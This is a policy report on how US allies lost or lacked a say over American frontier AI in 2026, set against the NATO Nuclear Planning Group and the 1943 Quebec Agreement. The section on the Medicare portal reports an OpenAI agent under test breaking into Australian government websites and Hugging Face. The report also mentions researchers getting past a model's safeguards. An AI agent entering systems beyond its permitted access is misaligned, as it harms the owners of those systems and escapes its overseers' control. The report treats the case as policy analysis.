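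Very few people had advance warning. Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and their report had reached the government, which contacted Anthropic on the Friday it sent the letter. In the letter, Lutnick gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's claim that the company had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns.

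Allies were further from the decision than either company. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, accuses the administration of blindsiding them. Even the State Department, which might have spoken up for them, had no guaranteed part in the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of export controls, told a congressional hearing in July that such letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, as licence applications do (S&P Global, 2026). Yet Britain knew a good deal about the matter, because the British institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its release.

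### How the restrictions ended

European politicians took the order as a warning about dependence. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technological sovereignty, called it "another wake-up call". According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation relying on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight". More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

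The leaders of the G7 countries met in France within days of the order. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports attempts at the summit to renegotiate a scheme for giving "trusted partners" access to the most advanced models. The heads of three AI companies also attended and proposed an American-led coalition. The first relaxation helped only American organisations, so allied lobbying appears to have achieved little at first.

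On 26 June, Lutnick exempted named organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The list included more than 100 companies and institutions, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026), and Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time". A French engineer at a listed American company could now use Mythos 5, but the French government's specialists could not.

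Four members of Congress also asked Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The questions covered his legal authority, his evidence and his criteria for restoring access, but none was about allies.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, in a letter to Anthropic's Tom Brown and a public post. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* includes the post. Some accounts give the date as 1 July, the day Anthropic made Fable available again.

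The allies did not regain access to Mythos on either date. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it was still coordinating with the government on access for its international partners. ENISA got Mythos 5 only in September, three months after the model's release to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive. The British institute did not get it either, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). If that is right, Britain, the ally with the best access in April, had fallen a version behind. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by September, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude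 Mythos 5* (2026), so it did not depend on Anthropic alone.

The American government, by contrast, received promises from Anthropic of earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for government tests. Anthropic made no matching promise to any allied government.

### The case for cutting off access

American officials were worried about a serious danger. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown, which doubts that the department had the authority it claimed, accepts that the models' reported abilities gave this fear a factual basis. On 2 June, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer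 yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. A week later it released Fable to the public. Officials who then read that Amazon had got round Fable's safeguards had some reason to be alarmed.

The need for speed and secrecy was another reason to act alone. A working bypass can spread online within hours, and consulting a dozen other governments about it means telling many more people that it exists. Each foreign partner also adds a place where a spy could steal access.

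These arguments explain the order's speed better than its breadth. The bypass of Fable's safeguards gave Mythos 5's users nothing new, because they were organisations that Anthropic had vetted and already allowed to use that model's hacking abilities. The risk of theft applied to American partners as much as to foreign ones. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using a rule about particular hostile countries to control access by all foreigners.

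Anthropic also disputes that the bypass was dangerous. By the company's own account, it tested eight other models on the one flaw for which Fable had written attack code, and all eight could produce the same demonstration. Kessler answered in Congress that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, and that the letter was based on its evaluation of the risks.

Most outside critics were more concerned about the damage to trust than about the bypass. Chatham House argued that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes would not better prepare the United States for an AI-enabled crisis, because it weakens the shared evidence and cooperation that governments would need. Just Security pointed to a presidential memorandum, published a week before the order, that seeks to prevent companies from disabling AI systems on which American forces depend. The administration then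 compelled Anthropic to do much the same to allied governments.

Kerry compares the order to the Snowden affair of 2013, when he was acting commerce secretary. President Obama then reassured Americans that a surveillance programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. Kerry thinks the Anthropic order similarly treated allies as adversaries and undermined the administration's own campaign to sell American AI abroad. The comparison is a good one with regard to trust, but European customers mostly kept buying American technology after 2013 and may do so again.

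### What kind of say would have kept allies connected

Information alone would have helped a little. A day's warning would have let a hospital or power company using Mythos finish a scan or move to another model, but it would still have lost access.

Consultation might have narrowed the order. British testers could have told the Commerce Department how serious they thought the bypass was, and European officials could have explained which systems they were trying to protect. But they would have had to do this on a Friday afternoon, and American officials could easily have said, as they did in October 1973, that there was no time.

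Joint planning would probably have changed the most. The letter of 26 June shows that the department could exempt organisations by name, together with their foreign staff. If Washington and its allies had agreed such a list beforehand, with security conditions for everyone on it, Lutnick could have attached it to his first letter. Anthropic knew who its Mythos partners were, so it could have kept serving them while cutting off Fable's anonymous users. Like the nuclear guidelines of 1969, however, the list would have guided the American decision without binding it.

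A right of consent would have protected allied access in June, but it would be dangerous in a worse case. If a bypass really did let anyone attack a power grid, a single slow government could keep the model online.

The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* concludes that governments need a dedicated transatlantic forum to settle disputes over AI export controls before they cause friction. Such a forum would help most before an emergency, since it could hardly convene during one as short as that of 12 June.

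### The agent on the Medicare portal

In the Australian case, the American company OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, for example by browsing websites and running code. On 18 June, while searching for answers, the agent got into several Australian government websites and opened non-public Medicare statistics. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) gives this date and reports OpenAI's assurance that the agent reached no personal health records. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* describes the Medicare data as "non-sensitive".

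OpenAI did not notice the Medicare breach for weeks. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models, and the company began searching its records for similar incidents. It found the Medicare breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by writing to a publicly listed email address.

The public learned of the breaches two weeks later, in late September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced them and said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra too. On 29 September, SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that OpenAI had apologised and agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary inquiry.

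### The hearing in Sydney

That officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before the inquiry on 6 October. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined to come. Kwon apologised again, and the committee asked him why the company had not contacted ministers as soon as it found out. He said that his colleagues had seen it as "a technical situation" and had wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He accepted that this was not good enough.

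Kwon said OpenAI would now notify anyone affected at once, even before it fully understood what had happened. Kwon also said the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and now monitored models in real time during training tests, with an alarm for improper internet use. OpenAI had already applied the new notification policy in the week before the hearing, when it told the state government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

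Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same committee that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government sites and found none. The Australian government has set up a task force on the breaches and is considering new rules. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of such incidents. Until a law requires it, prompt notice depends on OpenAI's own policy, which the company can change.

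### What Australia lacked

Australia needed information first. A duty to report at once would have removed the wait between August and 10 September, which lasted at least ten days and perhaps almost six weeks. The delay seems to have done little harm this time, but a government cannot close a hole in its systems until it knows about it, and another intruder might have found the same hole.

A right to be told could not have helped allies before August, because OpenAI did not know about the breach either. Preventing it would have required changing how the company ran its tests. Joint planning could have done this if allies had helped write rules on when an agent under test may use the internet and who must watch it. Such rules might have required a precaution like the alarm OpenAI added afterwards. A right of consent would have helped less, because a government asked to approve a test would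 probably have relied on the company's assurance that the agent could not get out.

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who also distinguish having access to frontier models from having a say over them, want middle powers to build such models together. Members would then have a say over their own models, but this would not have kept an OpenAI agent out of an Australian website.

A consultative body of governments would also have depended at times on companies to report what they knew. Washington made the decision in the Mythos case and could have told its allies about it, but in the Medicare case OpenAI had the information, so Washington could have warned allies only if the company had warned it first. Even if laboratories now report incidents to Trump's AI task force, allies would still need Washington to promise to forward the reports that concern them. Australia is also outside NATO, so a body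 limited to NATO members would have left it out.

### Attempts to repair the gap

The EU has sought regular talks with Washington. In early July it had a delegation in the United States to settle the scope, level and frequency of a technology dialogue, which officials expected to cover frontier models, chip supplies and cybersecurity. Axios quoted a Commission spokesman as saying that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation". Such a dialogue could become a forum for consultation, but regular meetings alone would not oblige the Commerce Department to contact the EU before sending its next letter.

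After the midterm elections in November, Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said the administration had been wrong to withhold Mythos from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. She wants Australia to have priority access to the best American models, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. Priority access would have helped Australia on 12 June if it had survived the Commerce Department's letter, but it would not have helped on 18 June.

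## Proposals for a standing allied body on frontier AI, in NATO or beside it

In both episodes of June 2026, allies would have done better with rules agreed beforehand and a regular place to discuss them. NATO has had such a place for nuclear weapons, the Nuclear Planning Group, since 1966. An equivalent for frontier AI would be a natural proposal, but a limited search of web pages and news reports from 2023 to 2026, which did not cover academic preprints, found no text that proposes one by name. The comparison therefore rests on structural similarity. In both cases the United States controls a dangerous technology on which its allies depend, and the allies want some influence over decisions that Washington, or now an American company, will ultimately make.

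### The nuclear precedents that authors do use

Writers on AI governance often borrow from nuclear history, but they tend to choose institutions open to the whole world. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not secretly making weapons. A chip agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty would back it by barring states without certified rules on frontier AI from importing advanced chips. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, also had the IAEA in mind when he and Finland's president called for an international AI institution in September 2026, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). MIRI's *The Coalition*, an essay on a proposed international AI agreement,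 draws on nonproliferation, strategic arms reduction and bans on technologies, though its author admits that none of the best-known analogies captures the whole plan.

These precedents mostly concern how to stop dangerous technology from spreading, or how rivals can limit it together. The NPG deals with how a nuclear-armed country treats allies without nuclear weapons. Even if an international inspector had certified Anthropic's laboratory as safe, foreign users would still have lost their access on 12 June.

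The German Marshall Fund has called for a transatlantic forum on AI export controls. This forum would be closer to NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, since it would bring Washington and its allies together before a dispute arises. But it would deal with access and would not cover training or testing.

### What NATO already does about AI

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in 2021, when its members endorsed six principles for using AI in defence. They include reliability and governability, which covers the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. In its revised strategy of 2024, NATO describes frontier models as multi-purpose systems that can carry out complex tasks, and wants to use such technologies as soon as possible. It promises common standards, a network of test centres, staff training and closer monitoring of new developments, and offers allies a platform for exchanging information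 and good practice.

In October 2022 allied defence ministers set up a Data and AI Review Board of national representatives to help put the principles into practice. Its first task was to draft a certification standard that companies and institutions could use to check whether their AI projects complied with the principles.

All this would help a defence ministry that wants to buy an AI system to sort satellite photographs, for example. The ministry could test the system and ask whether an officer can overrule it. But by then the developer has trained the underlying model and decided when to release it and to whom. NATO's principles bind neither the company that makes those decisions nor the Commerce Department when it cuts off foreign users.

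Other work in and around NATO also focuses on using AI. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which is responsible for modernising the alliance's forces, concentrates on making military data good enough for AI systems to learn from and use. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) proposes building AI into the alliance's shared digital systems. These are sensible aims for armies that have to fight together, but an army could achieve all of them and still get no warning before its supplier switched off a model.

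### The Ankara summit

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July 2026, a week after the Commerce Department withdrew its controls on Anthropic's models. They devoted half a sentence of *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) to AI, announcing that allies were "adopting powerful AI models". They did not mention who would supply the models or what would happen if the supplier stopped.

Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who once led NATO's cyber policy, had predicted that allies would discuss AI in the margins of the summit because they avoid formal discussion of subjects on which they disagree. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*, which relays her comments to Politico, also reported that the State Department's cyber bureau was sending nobody because it was being reorganised. Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to attend partly to reassure allies that Washington would not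 "alienate them" over access to AI models.

NATO's consensus rule is a serious obstacle to putting a new body inside the alliance, because the United States could use it to keep American AI companies off the agenda for as long as it liked. The Nuclear Planning Group began because an American defence secretary suggested it, and an AI group inside NATO would probably need an American sponsor too.

### A multinational authority for military software

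After the summit, *NATO’s digital arsenal* (2026), an article from the European Council on Foreign Relations, proposed an independent multinational authority for a different kind of software, the command systems that combine data from drones, radars and intelligence intercepts into one picture of the battlefield. The authority would certify, manage and distribute the software, and all participating governments would be able to read the source code.

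The reason is experience with American control. A new American software framework for drones is nominally open source, but the US Air Force manages the updates, and European manufacturers complain that they cannot see substantial parts of the code. The article also cites Ukraine, which at first could not fire British and French cruise missiles at targets inside Russia. The software and data for planning the missions fell under American arms export rules, so Washington had to approve their use.

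The proposed authority would have more control over its software than the NPG has over nuclear weapons, because no single state could decide what went into an update. This arrangement would be hard to extend to frontier AI. ECFR cites Linux, an operating system whose code anyone can read and adapt, as an example of how it might work, but the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret and sell access to the models. They would have little reason to hand the weights to a committee of governments, several of which support competing companies.

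### The Atlantic Council's recommendations

The most detailed American recommendations on allies come from the Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), the final report of a commission that worked from October 2025 to June 2026. Its members included executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, although the Council does not attribute the findings to any individual member. The commission wants the United States to stay ahead in AI and thinks the country will need allies to do so.

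The commission advises against selling allies a purely American "AI stack", the package of chips, data centres, models and applications that an AI service needs. Allies fear that Washington could shut it off during a diplomatic quarrel. The commission prefers a mixture of American and allied technology, partly because allies can make up for American weaknesses in areas such as semiconductor manufacturing.

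Three of its recommendations would give allies something they lacked in June. One is an export framework under which AI products would meet safety and security standards that the United States and its allies write together. This is joint planning, but it covers products for sale, not experiments inside a laboratory. A company could meet every standard for an exported model and still let an unreleased agent get into an Australian website.

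The commission also wants a system for sharing information about AI risks, weaknesses and capabilities in real time. The United States and Britain, which regularly test advanced models, would share their results with other countries. The commission suggests building on the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, in which government testing bodies cooperate, and using the Five Eyes in a similar way. Allies would be better informed, since they could learn that a model was good at hacking into power stations without waiting for an invitation from its developer, but they would still have no right to ask for its release to be delayed while they fixed the stations' defences.

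Finally, the commission recommends that Washington coordinate contingency plans with allies and give them better assurances that their AI services will continue through "geopolitical events". That phrase fits a war or a blockade better than an order from the Commerce Department, although the recommendation sounds like a response to the letter of 12 June. An assurance would have helped in June only if it had bound the department, and the commission does not explain how an assurance would do that.

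Several other recommendations aim to sell and spread the technology. The commission proposes, for instance, posting AI attachés to important American embassies and including allied products in a programme that sends technical volunteers to developing countries. Nothing in its chapters on allies would give them a say in whether a company trains a model or when it releases one.

### The case for relying less on Washington

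*Europeanising NATO*, published in November by ICDS (2026), a defence research centre in Estonia, takes nearly the opposite position. It argues that European allies must be able to use AI in defence, especially advanced models, without the United States. It calls for Europeans to introduce military AI faster and more coherently, and to build a whole AI ecosystem of their own.

Europeans have good reason to doubt agreed principles. They had assumed that American policy would stay within the consensus on responsible military AI, and that the AI weapons they bought from the United States would comply with it. ICDS thinks the second Trump administration then dropped many of the concerns behind NATO's strategy because it wanted to move faster than China. The same doubt applies to any AI version of the Nuclear Planning Group, which would mainly produce more non-binding guidelines.

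Independence would take a long time, however, because Europe lags far behind in models and computing power. A separate European effort may also cause difficulties within the alliance. GLOBSEC's *AI and Allied Defence* identifies the greatest risk as an unmanaged split between NATO, which wants allied forces' systems to work together, and the EU, which wants technological sovereignty. Europeans could reasonably build their own models and seek a consultative body at the same time, since an alternative supplier would make it easier to complain about the American one.

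None of these proposals sets out the members, powers and procedures of an NPG for AI. The rest of this section considers how one might work. Answers given without a source are this report's own inferences.

### Who would belong

A body inside NATO would include Iceland but not Japan, South Korea or Australia. Limiting membership to NATO countries made sense for nuclear planning because the weapons defended NATO territory. The effects of AI are not confined to that territory, and an American AI agent has already accessed Australian Medicare files. NATO's revised strategy allows for cooperation with like-minded partners on reducing AI risks, so Japan or Australia could attend some meetings as guests, but NATO members would make the decisions.

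Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* offers a better list of members, though for a much more ambitious scheme. The founders would be the Five Eyes countries plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which it counts as essential to the semiconductor supply chain. The Atlantic Council's commission raises the possibility that contributions to the supply chain might partly replace traditional military commitments in an alliance. On that view, Japan and South Korea would have as strong a claim to a seat as any European ally.

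A consultative body could borrow the NPG's early mix of permanent and rotating seats. A small core of chip suppliers and countries with good testing institutes would meet often, and the other members would take turns in the remaining seats. The body could also adopt NATO's old rule of giving "special weight" to the countries most directly concerned. That might be the Netherlands in a discussion of chip controls, and it would be the country whose computers were entered if an AI agent broke into them.

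All of this favors a body beside NATO. It would lack the alliance's staff and established procedures, at least at first, but it could include the Pacific allies and would not need 32 governments to agree before it discussed anything. France, which has stayed out of the NPG, could also join without reopening the argument over that decision.

### Whether companies would attend

The firms that build American missiles have no seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group (NPG), and the group doesn't need them there, because the government owns the missiles and knows what they do. With frontier AI, the company that builds a model usually knows more about it than the government does, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case.

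NATO already talks to industry. Allies met leaders of the cyber industry at its headquarters on 18 November for an annual conference on cyber defence (NATO, 2026). Such a conference helps people get to know each other, but it is poorly suited to settling when a company should report an accident. The Atlantic Council's commission includes many company executives, yet it leaves open what role industry should play in alliances.

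Companies should probably give evidence to the allied body but not vote in it. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI, and that such choices belong to democratic processes. OpenAI looks mainly to the US government to make these choices, which is less reassuring to Australians, who cannot vote in American elections.

The companies might deal with a committee of officials like NATO's High Level Group. Each company would brief the committee separately, since rivals would not want to reveal their release dates to one another, and would leave before the governments discussed what to do. The committee would also give companies a known contact for reporting bad news, which OpenAI seems to have lacked in the Australian case.

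### How it would handle secrets

American officials have good reasons to keep some test results to themselves. The Next Web reports that during a government test Mythos found weaknesses in classified American systems within hours. An ally would learn a lot about the model from the full results, but so would any spy who obtained them. The government's cyber tests under the executive order of 2 June are also classified.

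The Atlantic Council's commission suggests that a system for sharing information about AI risks use encryption, access controls and records that auditors can check. These measures protect information on its way to an ally, but do not determine how much to send. Ministers need to know roughly what a model can do, which of their systems are in danger and how long they have. They rarely need the model's weights or working attack code. A warning could therefore go to every member, while the technical details went only to a few cleared specialists at bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Those specialists would need a standing exemption from American export controls, or the next letter from the Commerce Department might shut them out when their advice was most useful.

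Trade secrets create a problem that the NPG hardly had. West German ministers could see American targeting plans without a company at home that stood to profit from them. But France has Mistral, which builds its own AI models and would benefit from knowing what Anthropic is about to release. Members would have to promise not to pass such information to their own companies, and to punish officials who did, but American companies may not trust those promises.

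Too much secrecy has a price as well, as Washington gradually learned from its allies' ignorance about nuclear weapons in the 1950s.

### What its guidelines would cover

In September 2026 a group of world leaders called for mandatory tests before companies deploy advanced models, independent evaluations, and shared reports of serious safety incidents. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists the leaders of Australia, Canada and Germany among the 22 signatories, but not those of the United States, Britain, France or China. Their proposals would make a reasonable first agenda for an allied body, but it would also have to address an American order that cuts off allied users, which the proposals do not cover.

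NATO's Athens guidelines of 1962 linked consultation to the time available, and guidelines on AI could do the same. The table gives this reference's own suggestions for how they might deal with four situations.

| Situation | Time to consult | What the guidelines could promise |
|---|---|---|
| A company plans to release a much more capable model. | Weeks | Allied testers try the model first and send their views to Washington and the company. |
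| A company plans to test agents that can reach the internet. | Months for the general rules, little for each test | The company follows rules on monitoring and internet access that allies helped write. |
| Someone finds a way round a model's safeguards. | Hours | Washington can cut off other users at once but keeps a list of allied agencies connected. |
| An agent breaks into an ally's computers. | None | Whoever discovers it tells the ally within a fixed number of hours. |

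Some of this would need only small changes to existing practice. Allied testers could ask to share part of the 30 days that American officials may get with a new model before other early users do. OpenAI has shown that it can report a break-in within 48 hours. The rules on testing agents would do the most to prevent another Medicare breach, but they would be harder to agree on because they would affect a laboratory's daily work and might slow it down.

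Washington would remain free to ignore the guidelines, as it was with NATO's guidelines of 1969. The companies could be bound more firmly, for example by promising in their contracts with allied governments to follow the guidelines. But no contract with Anthropic would have overridden the letter of 12 June.

### What would trigger a meeting

The leaders who signed the September statement want an institution under the United Nations to bring governments together when AI systems cross certain thresholds of ability. They left the thresholds to be negotiated later. An allied body could also use thresholds to decide when to meet. A threshold for hacking ability might have brought governments together in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, and given them two months to agree on a list of protected users before the Commerce Department acted. It would not have helped Australia, where the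 trouble came from a badly supervised test.

The body would therefore need to meet after certain events too, such as an order that cuts off its members or an AI system's intrusion into a member's networks. It would also need to settle who can call a meeting, a question the United States left unanswered for nuclear weapons in 1968. Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty offers a more generous model, because allies must consult whenever any of them believes a member's security is under threat. A European government could have invoked it after the letter of 12 June, although it would have had to persuade the others that losing an AI model threatened its security. Australia has not signed the treaty, so a body beside NATO would need a similar rule.

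Some emergencies would leave no time for a meeting. The Atlantic Council's commission asks what happens to mutual defence when automated systems interact much faster than governments can consult, but it offers no answer. In such an emergency, ministers could meet only afterwards, to find out whether the Americans and their companies had followed the guidelines.

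## Aschenbrenner's coalition of democracies and the Quebec Agreement of 1943

An allied body like NATO's Nuclear Planning Group would leave the final decision to Washington. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI smarter than people, had already suggested a precedent that gave an ally more say. In *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published on 4 June 2024, he predicted that the American government would take charge of building superintelligence and form a coalition of democracies to help. He thought the coalition might resemble the Quebec Agreement of 1943, a secret pact in which Britain and the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb against anyone else without each other's consent.

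### The national project and its allies

Aschenbrenner expected AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence soon afterwards. Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) gives Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI as technology that can automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner argues that the US government will not leave anything so powerful to start-ups. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the leading laboratories will merge more or less voluntarily, Congress will spend trillions on chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site. The government could do this without nationalising the companies, by working with them as the Pentagon works with Boeing or through a joint venture.

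Aschenbrenner argues for government control because private companies could not keep Chinese spies from stealing the model weights, and because competition would make it hard for any of them to slow down for safety. He also thinks a chief executive should not command superintelligence, just as one should not command a nuclear arsenal.

Near the end of the chapter, Aschenbrenner describes two groups of allied countries. The inner group would develop superintelligence together. Britain would contribute the AI company DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain, and NATO members and other close democratic allies would add a broader industrial base. Counting DeepMind as a British contribution is odd, because Google has owned it since 2014. Aschenbrenner also leaves Taiwan off his list of partners, although in another chapter he compares its importance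 to that of Berlin in 1960 if most of the world's uranium had been there.

The outer group could include dictatorships. The coalition would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with countries in this group and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept restrictions on technology with military uses. The models for this arrangement are the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency and Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Aschenbrenner does not mention giving these countries any say in the project.

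### Whether allies could stop anything

For the inner group, Aschenbrenner says that a united effort would "provide helpful checks and balances on wielding the power of superintelligence". It is unclear whether these checks include a veto. If the coalition followed the Quebec Agreement literally, each member would need the others' consent to use superintelligence against outsiders. But Aschenbrenner writes only that the coalition "might look like" the agreement, and he does not say whether every member would have to agree or only a majority. Two countries signed in 1943, whereas NATO alone now has 32 members, and a president who could accept a veto from one ally might well refuse to give one to about thirty.

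Other parts of the chapter are hard to reconcile with an allied veto. Aschenbrenner wants one "sane chain of command" and trusts the American constitution, courts and armed forces to restrain it. He also wants the computing clusters built in the United States, so allied governments could not switch them off. He doesn't want to repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which was hidden even from the vice president. He suggests that the Senate confirm the AI project's senior officials, but proposes no similar role for allied parliaments. He admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances or the chain of command would function.

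In one of Aschenbrenner's examples, safety tests on the next model give ambiguous results, and the project's leaders are considering a three-month delay when they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He doesn't say whether an ally such as Japan could insist on the delay. A consent clause like the one in the 1943 Quebec Agreement would not help, because it covered the use of a finished weapon. An ally worried about losing control of an AI system would need a say while the developers were still training it.

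### The bargain of 1943

Britain got its consent clause after its bargaining position had weakened. In July 1941 a British committee concluded that an atomic bomb was feasible, but American officials largely ignored its findings for months. In October President Roosevelt offered Churchill a coordinated or even joint effort. Churchill took until December to reply, and the two programmes stayed separate. By the summer of 1942 the Americans had overtaken the British. John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British project, warned Churchill that Britain's pioneering work was "a dwindling asset" and urged him to merge the projects while Britain still had something to contribute. By then Roosevelt's scientific advisers had decided they could manage without British help. They restricted the exchange of information, Britain stopped sending scientists, and the Americans ended the exchange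 altogether.

Churchill appealed to Roosevelt, and on 19 August 1943 they signed an agreement in Quebec. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) reproduces the text, which refers to the bomb project by its British code name, Tube Alloys. The table compares the agreement's main terms with Aschenbrenner's plan.

| Subject | Quebec Agreement | Aschenbrenner's coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Use against each other | Neither country will ever do this. | He cites this promise as a model. |
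| Use against others | Each country needs the other's consent. | He cites this too, but does not say which members could refuse. |
| Telling others | Each country needs the other's consent. | He wants strict security but gives no rule for allies. |
| Commercial benefits | The American president sets the terms for Britain. | Companies develop civilian uses later. He does not mention an allied share. |
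| Running the project | A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian agrees the programme of work. | He leaves this open. |

The agreement thus combined consent over use with joint planning. The Combined Policy Committee in Washington could also allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about what the agreement meant, but it met only eight times in two years. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, learned that he was its chairman on the morning of the first meeting. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, used the agreement's vaguer passages to limit what British scientists could see.

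In return for these rights, Britain let the president decide what it could do commercially with atomic energy after the war. The rule against sharing information with third parties without consent also restricted Britain. In 1944 American officials discovered that the British had promised France nuclear information after the war in exchange for patents. The United States and Canada objected, and Britain broke its promise to the French.

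### How Britain gave its consent

The consent clause was used once. On 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test explosion, the Combined Policy Committee met at the Pentagon. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945), Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson told the committee that the British government agreed to the use of the weapon against Japan. He added that Churchill might wish to discuss it with President Truman at their coming conference near Berlin. The committee noted the agreement of both governments and then discussed what Truman might tell Stalin about the bomb.

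The minutes record no British conditions and no discussion of targets. Stimson expected that the United States would probably use the bomb within a few weeks of the conference. Britain was also at war with Japan, so there is little reason to think its government wanted to refuse. If it had refused, it could not have stopped an American bomber from taking off. Washington still obtained and recorded its consent, which makes the clause more than a courtesy, but it was never tested in a disagreement.

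### How the consent clause ended

At first the two governments meant to continue the partnership after the war. In November 1945, according to State Department records, Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. American and British officials also drafted a replacement for the Quebec Agreement. Robert Patterson, the new secretary of war, told the British that it would completely supersede the old text, including the restriction on commercial uses. Ending that restriction would have benefited Britain, but the draft also reduced mutual consent on the use of weapons to "prior consultation".

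The governments never agreed on the details. In April 1946 Truman told Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, that he did not think the November statement obliged the United States to help Britain build an atomic plant.

Congress then went much further with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act. It created a category of "restricted data" that officials could not share with any foreign country, including how to build the bomb that Britain had helped invent. Truman signed the act on 1 August, and it took full effect at the beginning of 1947. British scientists who had worked on the bomb lost access to papers they had just written. Some cooperation survived, mostly on obtaining uranium, and Dean Acheson of the State Department assured the Combined Policy Committee that the act did not seem likely to affect its work for the present.

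Many members of Congress did not know they were breaking commitments to Britain, because Roosevelt had told them about neither the Quebec Agreement nor a second promise he made to Churchill in September 1944. He had promised that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. The American copy of that promise was lost among Roosevelt's papers for years, apparently because someone thought the code name "Tube Alloys" referred to naval guns or boiler tubes.

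The consent clause remained in force for about a year after the technical cooperation ended. In May 1947 American officials told Congress's atomic energy committee about the Quebec Agreement, and the committee's members were furious that a foreign government could veto the use of American weapons. Robert Lovett, who was then under secretary of state, later recalled that Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper had pressed hard to end the clause, and that removing it was a prominent aim of the talks that followed. On 7 January 1948 the three governments replaced the Quebec Agreement with a *modus vivendi*, an interim arrangement that allowed a limited exchange of technical information and contained no right of consent.

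American officials drew it up as a minute of the Combined Policy Committee. According to speaking notes in the State Department's files, such an arrangement did not need the Senate's approval. Roosevelt had not sought that approval for the original agreement either, so another informal document could undo it.

### What the precedent is worth

Britain's right of consent was therefore clear on paper, became a formality on the one occasion it applied, and disappeared once the United States no longer needed British help. There were other causes too. In September 1945 a Soviet defector, Igor Gouzenko, revealed a spy ring in Canada. The case became public in early 1946 with arrests, including that of the British physicist Alan Nunn May, and made sharing secrets with Britain politically very difficult. Because the agreement was secret, Congress also felt no duty to keep its promise when it wrote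 the new law. American officials did negotiate their way out of the clause instead of ignoring it, which suggests they thought it had some force.

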